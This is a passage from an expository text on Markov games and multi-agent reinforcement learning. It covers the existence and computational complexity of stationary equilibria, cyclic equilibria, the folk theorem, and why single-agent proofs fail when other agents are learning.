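In this example, the agent only needs to remember one step. But if the opponent plays its favourite action only 60% of the time, every past action is some evidence about which action that is. The best response is to count all the lefts and rights so far and play against the more frequent one, which the agent can't do if it remembers only a fixed number of recent steps. Zhu and Lin show more generally that the opponent's type is a hidden part of the state, so finding a best response means solving a POMDP. The agent can again add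 its belief to the state.

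## Can several optimising agents always settle on stationary policies?

Suppose every agent chooses its policy taking the others' policies into account. A stationary equilibrium always exists in a Markov game with finitely many players, states and actions and a discount factor below 1. But an equilibrium with memory may give every player a higher return, and nobody knows a fast general method for finding a stationary equilibrium. The players here all know the rules of the game, so none has to learn from data.

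### Opposed interests and shared interests

Shapley's 1953 existence proof covers two players when one player's gain is always the other's loss. The value of a one-shot game of this kind is the highest expected payoff that the first player can guarantee, whatever the second does, if it may choose its action at random. Shapley used this value where Bellman's equation has a maximum:

$$(Tv)(s) = \operatorname{val}_{a,b}\Big\{ r(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, v(s') \Big\}.$$

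If every payoff in a one-shot game changes by at most $c$, the game's value changes by at most $c$. So $T$ is a contraction, as it was for a single agent, and has exactly one fixed point $V^*$. Playing optimally in the one-shot game at each state gives each player a stationary policy.

The earlier game from Garrido-Merchán alternates between two states, whose one-shot games have values 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the fixed point satisfies $V^*(1) = 0.9\,V^*(2)$ and $V^*(2) = 1 + 0.9\,V^*(1)$, so $V^*(1) \approx 4.74$ and $V^*(2) \approx 5.26$. Both players randomise in both states. They wouldn't have to if only one player had a choice in each state. Hansen and Nie (2025) note in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* that Shapley also considered this case.

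Neither player gains from using memory in these games. The first player's stationary policy guarantees it at least $V^*$ against every opponent, including those with memory, and the second player's policy holds the first player to at most $V^*$. Every equilibrium therefore has the same payoffs.

Memory is also unnecessary when all players have the same reward function. They can plan as one agent choosing everyone's actions, which makes the problem an MDP, so some deterministic stationary joint policy is optimal. It is an equilibrium because no deviation can raise the shared reward. But there may be worse equilibria. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two players each choose A, B or C. Both get 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B and 4 if both choose C. They lose 20 if one chooses A and the other B, and get nothing otherwise. All three matching pairs are equilibria because neither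 player can gain by switching alone.

### Any number of players, any rewards

With other reward functions, a one-shot game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so no single number can replace the maximum in Bellman's equation. Fink and Takahashi proved in separate 1964 papers that a stationary equilibrium still exists. Farina gives a short proof based on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

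Let $v_i(s)$ be player $i$'s value when everyone follows the stationary policies $\pi$, and let $q_i(s,a)$ be its value if it first plays $a$ in state $s$ and then returns to $\pi_i$. The gain from the action is $g_i(s,a) = \max\{0,\, q_i(s,a) - v_i(s)\}$. Now move every player's policy towards the actions that have gains:

$$\pi_i'(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_i(a \mid s) + g_i(s,a)}{1 + \sum_b g_i(s,b)}.$$

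A combination of stationary policies is a finite list of probabilities, and the possible lists form a closed, bounded and convex set. The new policies vary continuously with the old ones. By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous map from such a set to itself leaves some point unchanged.

Suppose player $i$ had a gain in state $s$ at this fixed point. Since $v_i(s)$ is the average of $q_i(s,a)$ over the actions the player uses, at least one of those actions has no gain. The formula would divide that action's probability by a number greater than 1 and so change it, which is impossible at a fixed point. Therefore no player has a gain in any state, and the policies pass the one-step check from the fixed-policy case. This makes them an equilibrium, even against deviations that use memory.

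The proof needs discounting because $\gamma < 1$ ensures that the linear system for the values $v_i$ has one solution, which varies continuously with the policies. Without discounting, a finite game may have no stationary equilibrium. Thuijsman, Vrieze and Flesch (1997) describe a three-player game that has no stationary equilibria, even approximate ones. Its only equilibria rotate through a cycle of policies.

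### Infinitely many states

Discounted games with countably many states still have stationary equilibria, according to the history of existence results in Levy (2013), *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*. Constraints on the players can make the proof harder. One approach is to find a fixed point among occupancy measures, which requires the set of these measures to be compact, meaning that every sequence has a subsequence with a limit in the set. With infinitely many states, compactness can fail because visits can shift to ever higher-numbered states along a sequence of measures, so that no subsequence has a limit. *Constrained discounted stochastic games* (2021) notes this problem and proves existence by another method.

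With a continuum of states, even unconstrained games can fail to have a stationary equilibrium. Fixed-point theorems need a notion of closeness between policies that makes the set of policies compact and the payoffs continuous, and these two requirements conflict. Suppose the states are the numbers from 0 to 1, and two players follow the same policy, choosing left and right in alternating intervals, so their actions always match. As the intervals shrink, each player's policy approaches a fair coin toss in every state, in the sense of closeness that makes the set compact. But two players tossing separate coins match only half the time, so a payoff for matching is discontinuous at the limit.

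Levy constructs a game with finitely many players and actions in which one player acts at a time and the only randomness is in the players' choices. Part of the state is an endless sequence of plus and minus signs. The current player wants to match the next player's action if the first sign is plus, and to do the opposite if it is minus. After each action, the first sign drops out and the next player acts. Two states that differ only in their first sign therefore lead to the same next state, but the current player has opposite preferences in them. Whatever probabilities the next player uses in that next state, the current player has a strict preference in at least one of the two earlier states. Levy proves that no measurable stationary policies can satisfy all these preferences at once, even approximately. The game does have equilibria in which players use the history.

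The paper's second example was meant to cover games whose transitions include noise spread over the states, but it contained an error. In a corrigendum, Levy and McLennan (2014) replaced it with an eight-player game that has no stationary equilibrium at any discount factor. Games with this kind of noise always have approximate stationary equilibria.

### What equilibria with memory can pay

The repeated prisoner's dilemma from earlier has one state, so a stationary policy is a fixed probability of cooperating. Defecting earns more against any such policy because it pays 5 instead of 3 when the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 when the other player defects. The only stationary equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player a discounted total of 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

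Now suppose both players use a grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. Cooperation earns $3/(1-\gamma)$, and a player that defects earns 5 once and then at most 1 per step. Cooperating is at least as good if

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \ge 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which holds when $\gamma \ge 1/2$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each player earns 30 instead of 10. Garrido-Merchán compares this threshold with the 2/3 needed for tit-for-tat, which punishes a single defection for only one step and so deters it less.

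This is consistent with the single-agent theorem, which compares one agent's policies while holding everyone else's fixed. Against a grim trigger, "always cooperate" is a stationary best response and earns the same 30. But a player who adopted it would give the other player a reason to defect. The grim trigger's memory is valuable because it changes the other player's best response.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can't sustain cooperation if their policies depend only on the time step. Defecting now doesn't change what the other player does later, so each player defects at every step. Players can sustain cooperation if the state records whether anyone has defected, because the grim trigger is then a stationary policy. Which equilibria count as stationary therefore depends on what the state includes.

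The folk theorem describes which payoffs players can achieve in a repeated game when they remember past play. A list of payoffs, one for each player, is feasible if it is a weighted average of the payoffs in the one-shot game. A player's security level is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it. If feasible payoffs give every player more than its security level, some equilibrium has those payoffs as its average per step whenever the discount factor $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. The average here is the discounted return multiplied by $1-\gamma$. In this equilibrium, the players follow a schedule of actions with the right average, and if a player deviates, the others hold the first deviator to its security level for ever. A deviator gains at most a fixed amount once and loses something at every later step, so a patient enough player won't deviate.

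In the prisoner's dilemma the security level is 1. The players could cooperate half the time and have player 1 alone defect the other half, which gives player 1 an average payoff of 4 and player 2 an average of 1.5. Player 2 would accept this because the alternative is a payoff of 1. So the theorem allows unfair outcomes as well as cooperative ones, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán concludes that saying players reached "an equilibrium" of such a game gives almost no information about what they earned.

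If the players see only noisy signals of each other's actions, they sometimes punish someone who cooperated, so an equilibrium involves a trade-off between deterring defection and punishing cooperators by mistake. In 1990, Abreu and colleagues analysed these games using a counterpart of Bellman's equation that is solved for the whole set of equilibrium payoffs instead of one number per state.

Stationary equilibria are attractive because they are simple and don't rely on threats a player would not want to carry out, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*.

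### Two players who cannot settle on a fixed action

*Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, gives a small game whose stationary equilibrium is already awkward to find. Player 1 controls state 1 and player 2 controls state 2. In each state, the controlling player can "keep" the process there or "send" it to the other state. The discount factor is 3/4, and the rewards are as follows.

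| State | Action | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | send | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | keep | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | send | 0 | 0 |

Each player earns something by keeping but may earn more in the other player's state. In each of the four pairs of deterministic stationary policies, one player would gain by changing its policy. The last two columns show that player's value in the state it controls.

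| Player 1 | Player 2 | Who gains by switching | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep | keep | player 1 | 4 | 9 |
| send | keep | player 2 | 4 | 5.14 |
| send | send | player 1 | 0 | 4 |
| keep | send | player 2 | 0 | 4 |

Each switch leads to the next row, and the last leads back to the first. Since a stationary equilibrium must exist, at least one player has to randomise. A player randomises only if both its actions have the same value.

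Suppose player 1 is indifferent in state 1. Keeping for ever earns it $1/(1-3/4) = 4$, so $V_1(1) = 4$. Sending must also be worth 4, so $\tfrac34 V_1(2) = 4$ and $V_1(2) = 16/3$. If player 2 sends with probability $q$, player 1's value in state 2 is

$$V_1(2) = q \cdot \tfrac34 \cdot 4 + (1-q)\left(3 + \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac{16}{3}\right) = 7 - 4q,$$

which equals 16/3 only if $q = 5/12$. So player 2 must randomise too. By the same reasoning $V_2(2) = 4$ and $V_2(1) = 16/3$. If player 1 sends with probability $p$, then

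$$V_2(1) = p\left(3 + \tfrac34 \cdot 4\right) + (1-p)\,\tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac{16}{3} = 4 + 2p,$$

so $p = 2/3$. If either player randomises, the other must as well, and only these probabilities work. The equilibrium is therefore unique.

Player 1 randomises in this game only because any other probability would give player 2 a strict preference, and player 1 would then no longer be indifferent. In games such as matching pennies, players randomise to stop an opponent from predicting a simultaneous move. That reason doesn't apply here, because the game has no simultaneous moves or hidden information.

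### Why action values are not enough

In an MDP, an agent that knows the value of each action in each state can pick the best one. In this game, the equilibrium action values don't determine the policy. Player 1's two actions in state 1 are both worth 4 to it, so the values alone don't determine how often it should use each.

Comparing the other player's action values doesn't help either. Suppose we raise player 2's reward from 0 to 0.25 in two cases: when player 1 keeps in state 1, and when player 2 sends in state 2. In the new stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 1/2 instead of 2/3, and player 2 still sends with probability 5/12. Yet all the action values are the same as before:

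| State | Action | Worth to player 1 | Worth to player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | send | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | keep | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | send | 3 | 4 |

The extra reward exactly offsets a fall in player 2's value in state 1, from 16/3 to 5. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every game of this type with two states, at most two actions and no deterministic stationary equilibrium has such a twin. They note that an algorithm might avoid the problem by storing state values as well as action values. That could work in this example because player 2's value in state 1 is $4 + 2p$.

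### Why value iteration goes round in circles

Value iteration applies the Bellman operator repeatedly. In a turn-taking game, the player who controls a state picks their best action given the current values, and the algorithm then updates both players' values. Let $D_1 = V_1(2) - V_1(1)$ and $D_2 = V_2(1) - V_2(2)$ be the amounts by which each player prefers the other's state. Sending gives up an immediate reward of 1, so a player sends when $\tfrac34 D_i > 1$, or $D_i > 4/3$. In the stationary equilibrium, both differences equal 4/3.

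Starting from values of zero, both players first choose keep. The algorithm then enters this cycle:

| Player 1's choice | Player 2's choice | $D_1$ after the update | $D_2$ after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| send | keep | 3 | 2 |
| send | send | −2.25 | 1.5 |
| keep | send | −1 | 0 |
| keep | keep | 1.25 | −1 |
| keep | keep | 2.94 | −1.75 |

After the last row, player 1 sends and player 2 keeps, as in the first row. Both states then lead to state 2, so later rewards cancel, the differences return to exactly 3 and 2, and the cycle repeats forever. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that, from this start, no rule that picks an equilibrium of the one-shot game at each update makes the values converge to those of the stationary equilibrium.

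### Cyclic equilibria

The cycle contains a cyclic equilibrium. A cyclic policy is a finite list of stationary joint policies that the players use in rotation, and it is a cyclic equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating at any stage. The players need a shared clock, but no memory of what anyone has done. Zinkevich and colleagues also allow a referee to draw a joint action at each stage and tell each player its own action. The referee makes no difference when only one player acts.

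Value iteration works backwards, so the players use the table's rows from the bottom up. Suppose they start in state 1 at the stage where both would send. Player 1 sends, player 2 keeps three times and then sends the process back, and the pattern repeats every five steps. Player 2 gives up the process because it knows player 1 will return it at once, with a reward of 3.

Under this arrangement, player 1 gets 6.82 and player 2 gets 6.21, compared with 4 and 5.33 in the stationary equilibrium from the same state. So a clock can make both players better off, although it couldn't in the prisoner's dilemma. But if the process began in state 2 at the same stage, player 1 would get 4.57, less than its stationary value of 5.33.

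Zinkevich and colleagues tested how common such cycles are by generating games with random integer rewards from 0 to 99, random deterministic transitions and a discount factor of 0.75. They ran value iteration for 1,000 steps and counted a cycle if it had at most 100 stages. They generated 1,000 turn-taking games for each combination of 2 to 5 states and 2 to 10 actions. Value iteration settled into a cycle, possibly of length one, in 99.99% of these games. Of the games where it didn't find a stationary equilibrium, 48% had no deterministic stationary equilibrium, and the rest had one that it missed.

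They also tested games in which both players act at once, with 100 games for each size. In 26% of the games with ten states and three actions per player, all eight versions of value iteration tested failed to reach a stationary equilibrium. The version that maximises the players' total payoff at each step found a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time. The games had random rewards, so these results may not carry over to games with more structure.

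### How hard is a stationary equilibrium to compute?

Computer scientists place this problem in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution, often proved to exist by Brouwer's theorem, but for which nobody knows a fast general method. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would give one for the whole class, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to the class.

Finding an equilibrium is already PPAD-hard in a one-shot game between two players, which is a Markov game with one state and $\gamma = 0$. Deng and colleagues prove that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium in a general Markov game is PPAD-complete, so the problem stays in PPAD even with more states and time steps. They use the same map as Farina's proof and show that a policy the map barely changes is close to an equilibrium. Fink's original proof used Kakutani's theorem, which is related to Brouwer's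 but generally can't be used to show a problem is in PPAD.

One-shot games are much easier to solve if a referee draws a joint action from a known distribution and tells each player its part. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the referee. In a one-shot game, a linear program finds one quickly. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, prove that finding one in a Markov game is PPAD-hard if the referee's rule must be stationary, even with two players who take turns, a discount factor of 1/2 and a fixed margin of error. The referee doesn't help in a turn-taking game because there are no simultaneous actions to coordinate.

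The proof turns a circuit into a game. Each number in the circuit is between 0 and 1, and becomes a player's probability of choosing one of two actions in some state. The rewards and transitions force these probabilities to satisfy the circuit's rules in equilibrium, much as they forced the probabilities 2/3 and 5/12 in the two-state game.

Hansen and Nie simplify this proof and show that the problem is PPAD-hard for any margin below about 0.0006 when average payoffs per step are between 0 and 1. They also prove that finding an exact stationary equilibrium in a two-player turn-taking game is PPAD-complete, so if the numbers defining such a game are rational, it has a stationary equilibrium with rational probabilities. They construct three-player games whose only stationary equilibrium has irrational probabilities. With four players, finding an exact stationary equilibrium is at least as hard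 as comparing a sum of square roots with a given number.

### Why a clock makes the problem easier

Under a stationary policy, a player's best action in a state depends on the values of the states that may follow. Those values depend in turn on what everyone does when the process returns to the first state, so the policy and the values have to be found together. If the policy may depend on time, the players can work backwards from a distant last step. At each state and time they already know the values of the next step, so they only have to solve a one-shot game. With a referee, each of these games can be solved as a linear program. In a turn-taking game, the controlling player picks its best action.

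Players in an endless discounted game can ignore what happens far enough ahead with only a small loss. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards after the first 44 steps make up less than 1% of the largest possible return, so players can plan for those 44 steps and do anything afterwards. The result is an approximate equilibrium that needs a separate rule for each step. Finding equilibria without a referee can still be difficult when players act simultaneously, because the one-shot game at each step may itself be hard to solve.

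*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) examines whether stationary equilibria are easier to find when one player controls all the transitions and both players affect the rewards. Finding an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium in these games is still PPAD-complete, even with two actions per player. The problem becomes tractable if the players can draw a shared random number at the start and use it to choose stationary policies for the whole game. Efficient methods then apply because only the controlling player affects the occupancy measure, and that player's expected return is linear in it. But the players have to remember the draw, so their joint behaviour no longer depends on the state alone.

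*Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2023) considers many players who interact in pairs and whose rewards always sum to zero. Finding stationary equilibria is PPAD-hard in these games too, unless the network is a star, with one central player who interacts with all the others.

When two players have opposed interests, value iteration converges because Shapley's operator is a contraction, though it can be slow when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, show that a well-known faster method, which Filar and Tolwinski published in 1991 with a proof of convergence, can loop forever even in small games. They add a correction step that guarantees convergence, and in their tests the new method was several orders of magnitude faster than other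 methods with that guarantee.

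## Which step fails when the other agents are learning?

Both proofs assume that the last state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of what happens next. When the other agents learn, these probabilities also depend on earlier events, because those events shaped the other agents' current policies.

### What one agent faces

Let $h$ be the history of the game so far, including everyone's actions. Write $\pi^h_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$ for the probability that the others choose the actions $a_{-i}$ in state $s$ after learning from $h$. (If their learning rules involve chance, this is an average over the policies they may have reached.) Agent $i$ then faces

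$$\tilde P_h(s' \mid s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi^h_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a_i,a_{-i}), \qquad \tilde r_h(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi^h_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, r_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

These are the formulas for the induced MDP, except that $h$ now appears in them. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) studies agents that update only between episodes. Each agent faces a proper MDP within an episode, but a different one in each episode.

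Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving-target problem. In *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) explain that, for a learner, the same action in the same observed state can lead to different distributions of rewards and next states, so the best action changes. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return can change even while its own policy stays the same.

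### The lines that fail

The second line of the induction in the occupancy proof replaced $\Pr(s_{t+1}=s' \mid h_t=h, a_t=a)$ with $P(s' \mid s(h),a)$, so that the sum could group all histories ending in the same state. When the other agents are learning, the probability is $\tilde P_h(s' \mid s(h),a)$, which may differ between histories ending in the same state.

The two-state process from Puterman and Chan shows the effect. Suppose a gamble succeeds with probability 0.4 until a second agent sees one fail and learns to help, after which gambles succeed with probability 0.7. As before, the process is equally likely to begin in either state. In state 2 at the second step, the original policy, which has memory, gambles only if the process began in state 2, while its Markov replacement gambles with probability 0.375 wherever the process began. Both policies gamble in state 2 at the second step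 with total probability 0.3. Under the original policy, all of these gambles follow a failed one, so the process is in state 1 at the third step with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Under the replacement, only 0.1125 of the 0.3 follows a failure, so the probability of being in state 1 at the third step is 0.1125 × 0.7 + 0.1875 × 0.4, or about 0.154.

In the Bellman proof, the line that fails is the last inequality, which bounded the agent's continuation value using

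$$r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \le V^*(s).$$

When $\tilde r_h$ and $\tilde P_h$ replace $r$ and $P$, only the left-hand side depends on $h$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, state 2 is worth 30.9 before the second agent has seen a failure and 31.6 afterwards, so no single value solves Bellman's equation after both kinds of history. Garrido-Merchán describes the result for a learning agent as a Bellman operator whose fixed point keeps moving.

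The conclusion can still hold when the proof fails. In this example, "leave, gamble" is still best after every history, so the agent loses nothing by using a stationary policy. A loss requires a learner whose changes alter which action is best.

### When a clock is enough

In matching pennies, two players each show Heads or Tails. The agent earns 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match, and the opponent wants them to match. Suppose first that the opponent shows Heads at even steps and Tails at odd steps, whatever the agent does. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent with a clock wins every round and earns a discounted total of 10. An agent that shows Heads with the same probability at every step earns at most 5.26, by always showing Tails.

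More generally, if the other agents change on a known schedule that the agent can't affect, the subscript $h$ in the formulas becomes $t$. This is the earlier case of rules that change on a fixed schedule, so the agent needs a clock but no memory. The induction still works. Only the second half of the occupancy proof fails, because removing the clock requires the transition probabilities to be the same at every visit to a state.

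In some experiments, the agent's play has had no effect on what the opponent learned. Kim and colleagues describe earlier work by Al-Shedivat and others in which the opponent had already trained against copies of itself, and each new round used a version with one more step of that training. If the agent doesn't know how far the opponent has trained, memory can still help it find out, just as it helps with unknown transition probabilities.

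### When the order of actions matters

Now suppose the opponent learns from the agent's play. It counts the agent's past actions and shows whichever the agent has used more often, or Heads if they are tied. This is a simple case of fictitious play, in which a player best-responds to the frequencies of its opponent's past actions. Arslan and Yüksel (2015) note in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* that such a player wrongly assumes its opponent will keep drawing actions with those frequencies.

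Over four rounds, an agent can show each side twice in six different orders.

| Order | Rounds won |
|---|---|
| Tails, Heads, Tails, Heads | 4 |
| Tails, Tails, Heads, Heads | 3 |
| Tails, Heads, Heads, Tails | 3 |
| Heads, Tails, Tails, Heads | 3 |
| Heads, Tails, Heads, Tails | 2 |
| Heads, Heads, Tails, Tails | 2 |

In the top row, the opponent starts with Heads because the count is tied, and the agent wins with Tails. Tails is now ahead, so the opponent shows Tails and the agent wins with Heads, which ties the count again. In the fifth row, the agent shows Heads whenever the count is tied and loses those rounds. Every order ends with the count tied, so the agent can repeat it for ever with the same results. The action frequencies are equal in all six cases, but the long-run share of wins ranges from one half to one.

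An agent that plays a fixed mixture wins at most half the rounds in the long run. If it shows Tails with probability $p > 1/2$, its count of Tails eventually stays above its count of Heads. The opponent then always shows Tails, so the agent wins only when it shows Heads, which happens with probability $1-p$. If $p < 1/2$, the same reasoning shows that the agent eventually wins with probability $p$. If $p = 1/2$, the agent wins each round with probability $1/2$, because its choice is independent of the opponent's.

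Discounting changes the figures slightly.

| Policy | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails, Heads, repeated | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Heads, Tails, repeated | 0.67 | 4.74 | 49.7 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Best fixed mixture | 1.14 | 5.03 | 50.01 |

A small bias towards Tails beats a fair coin because the opponent plays Heads first and on every tie, and early rounds count for more. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best probability of Tails is about 0.53. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the advantage over a fair coin shrinks to zero as a share of the largest possible return.

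Discounting also makes the occupancies of the two alternating policies slightly unequal, because each policy's first action gets more discounted visits. With $\gamma = 0.9$, starting with Tails and alternating gives 5.26 discounted visits to Tails and 4.74 to Heads. The stationary replacement from the occupancy proof shows Tails with probability 0.526 at every step. It has exactly the same occupancy measure as the alternating policy, but earns 5.03 instead of 10. In an MDP, the two returns would be equal.

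The Bellman argument fails differently here than in the two-state process. After every history, the agent can work out what the opponent will show and win every remaining round, so the best continuation value is 10. This constant value satisfies Bellman's equation. But the maximising action is Heads after some histories and Tails after others, so the agent can't choose one maximising action per state.

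The agent needs only a clock to play the winning sequence, since nothing in this game is random. Memory becomes valuable if the agent sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose it shows the wrong side 10% of the time. An agent that keeps count of the sides it has shown still knows the opponent's next move and wins 90% of rounds. If the state included this count, the agent's rule would be stationary. An agent that follows the clock wins only half the rounds in the long run, because its mistakes make the count drift far from a tie for longer and longer stretches. During such a stretch the opponent shows the same side every time, and an agent that alternates wins only every other round. Against the earlier opponent, which copied the agent's last action, the same error rate reduced the clock-following agent's win rate only to 82%, because each mistake affected that opponent's play for just one round.

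### When there may be no fixed problem

The counting opponent follows a definite rule, so the agent faces a well-defined problem, even though the game's single state doesn't describe it. The same can be true when every agent learns. Kim and colleagues consider agents that each update their policy using only that policy and the latest batch of experience. The agents' joint policies then form a Markov chain, and an agent that knew all the learning rules could predict how its behaviour would affect that chain.

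This is no longer possible if the opponent chooses its learning rule in response to the agent's. Suppose the opponent finds out that the agent keeps count and always shows the side that a counting opponent wouldn't. It can then predict and match the agent's action every time, and the agent earns nothing. The agent might anticipate this and change its rule, the opponent might change its own in reply, and so on. The agent would then face a different opponent with each learning rule it might use, so "the best learning rule" is undefined until someone specifies how the opponent will respond.

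In matching pennies, the agent can avoid being exploited by tossing a fair coin at every step. This needs no memory and earns 5 on average when $\gamma = 0.9$, even against an opponent that knows the agent's rule. But this guaranteed payoff may be far below what the agent could earn with the best response to the opponent it actually meets. Guaranteed payoffs can also be low when the players' interests are not opposed. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee itself only 1 per round, while mutual cooperation gives each player 3.

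### Learners that ignore one another

The simplest way to train several agents is to let each run a single-agent algorithm as if the others were part of a fixed environment. A common choice is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of each action in each state. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and moving to $s'$, the agent updates the estimate by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\Big],$$

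where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If the others keep fixed stationary policies, the estimates converge to the action values of the induced MDP, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and reduces $\alpha$ at a suitable rate. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (2021) notes that this guarantee disappears when all the agents use Q-learning.

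Papoudakis and colleagues trace independent Q-learning to a 1993 paper by Tan. In 2015 Arslan and Yüksel wrote that researchers had tried standard Q-learning in specific multi-agent applications but had no analytical results for games with several states. For repeated games, they cited a proof that Q-learners can oscillate persistently in a game devised by Shapley. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) adds that experimenters had seen similar failures in games with several states, and that researchers have also proved non-convergence for other learning algorithms.

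Learners can also converge to a bad outcome. In the earlier coordination game from Garrido-Merchán, matching on A, B or C gives a payoff of 10, 6 or 4, and a mismatch of A and B gives −20. Suppose each player starts by trying all three actions equally often. Against such a partner, the average payoff is −3.33 for A, −4.67 for B and 1.33 for C, so both players learn to choose C and the pair gets 4 instead of 10. These averages are accurate while the partner is exploring, but it soon stops. Garrido-Merchán lists several remedies that make learners more optimistic, such as raising estimates faster than lowering them, or ignoring some of the worst results.

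In zero-sum games, policies can circle an equilibrium or spiral away from it even while average rewards look stable. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, a measure of the distance between the learners' policies and the equilibrium rises from 0.036 to 1.202 over 2,000 steps, while the return stays at zero. The average of the policies over time converges, but the final policy can be far from the equilibrium, so a developer who saves only the final policy may end up with a poor one.

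Kim and colleagues show that an agent can do worse by ignoring its influence on the opponent's learning. In their example, the agent chooses a number $x$ and earns $xy$, while the opponent chooses $y$ and earns $-xy$. Each player then takes one learning step, and the agent wants to maximize its payoff after that step. With a step size of 0.5 and $y = 1$, the step changes $x$ to $x + 0.5$ and $y$ to $1 - 0.5x$. An agent that ignores its influence treats the opponent's updated number as fixed, so it raises $x$ as long as that number is positive. It stops at $x = 2$, where the opponent's updated number is zero and the agent earns nothing. Starting at $x = 0$ would have earned it 0.5, and the best choice, $x = 0.75$, earns about 0.78.

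Learning by other agents also causes a problem for algorithms that train on a replay buffer, a store of past transitions. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* shows that, in a fixed MDP, data from several policies has the same distribution as data from a single memoryless one, so changes in the agent's own policy are harmless in this respect. The proof uses one fixed transition rule for all the data, but when other agents have been learning, the buffer contains transitions from several rules, some of them out of date.

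Even so, agents that learn side by side have often done well in practice. Papoudakis and colleagues report that independent Q-learning performed much better on a task in the video game StarCraft once researchers reweighted old experiences to reflect the other agents' current behaviour. They also cite self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself. TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in the 1990s and competed with the best human players. Later programs used self-play for Go and simulated movement tasks. They drew their opponents at random from current and earlier versions of themselves, so a policy had to do well against a range of opponents, not just the latest one.

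### Games in which learning settles down

The strongest guarantees apply to games with special structure. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) lists two main examples. In two-player zero-sum games, some forms of fictitious play and independent learning converge. In Markov potential games, a single function increases whenever one player improves its own return by changing its policy. Agents that adjust their policies gradually can therefore increase this function together, even though none of them is trying to. Games in which all players have the same rewards are a special case of Markov potential games.

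Garrido-Merchán discusses a 2003 theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell about "uncoupled" learners, whose updates may depend on their own payoffs and on what the others do, but not on the others' payoffs. No smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule that uses only the players' current behaviour converges to equilibrium in every game. In repeated games that have a deterministic equilibrium, a randomised uncoupled rule that remembers the last two rounds can always reach one, but remembering one round isn't enough.

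Yorulmaz and colleagues aim for a weaker solution, an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. The mixture of all the policies played during training replaces the referee. The players see only their own feedback and share no random numbers. If each player learns its exact action values after every episode, the error after $T$ episodes of $H$ steps is of order $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$. Halving the error then takes about 10 times as many episodes when $H = 3$, and about 1,300 times as many when $H = 10$. With discounting, players can ignore distant steps, and the number of episodes needed grows more slowly than exponentially with the required accuracy, though still faster than any polynomial. Under a standard assumption about the hardness of PPAD problems, Yorulmaz and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method can reach every such accuracy with a mixture of polynomially many policies.

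### Holding policies fixed for long phases

Arslan and Yüksel make the single-agent assumption hold temporarily by having all agents keep their policies fixed during long "exploration phases", apart from occasional random actions. Each agent therefore faces an ordinary MDP within a phase, and Q-learning can estimate its action values accurately. At the end of the phase, an agent keeps its policy if it is close to a best response. Otherwise it switches to a near-best response with some fixed probability and keeps its old policy with the remaining probability, which they call inertia.

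Inertia stops agents from repeatedly switching past each other. Suppose two agents want to choose the same side of a road but begin on opposite sides. If both always switch to their best response, they swap sides after every phase and never end up on the same side. If each switches independently with probability 1/2, there is a 1/2 chance after each phase that exactly one of them moves, which puts them on the same side.

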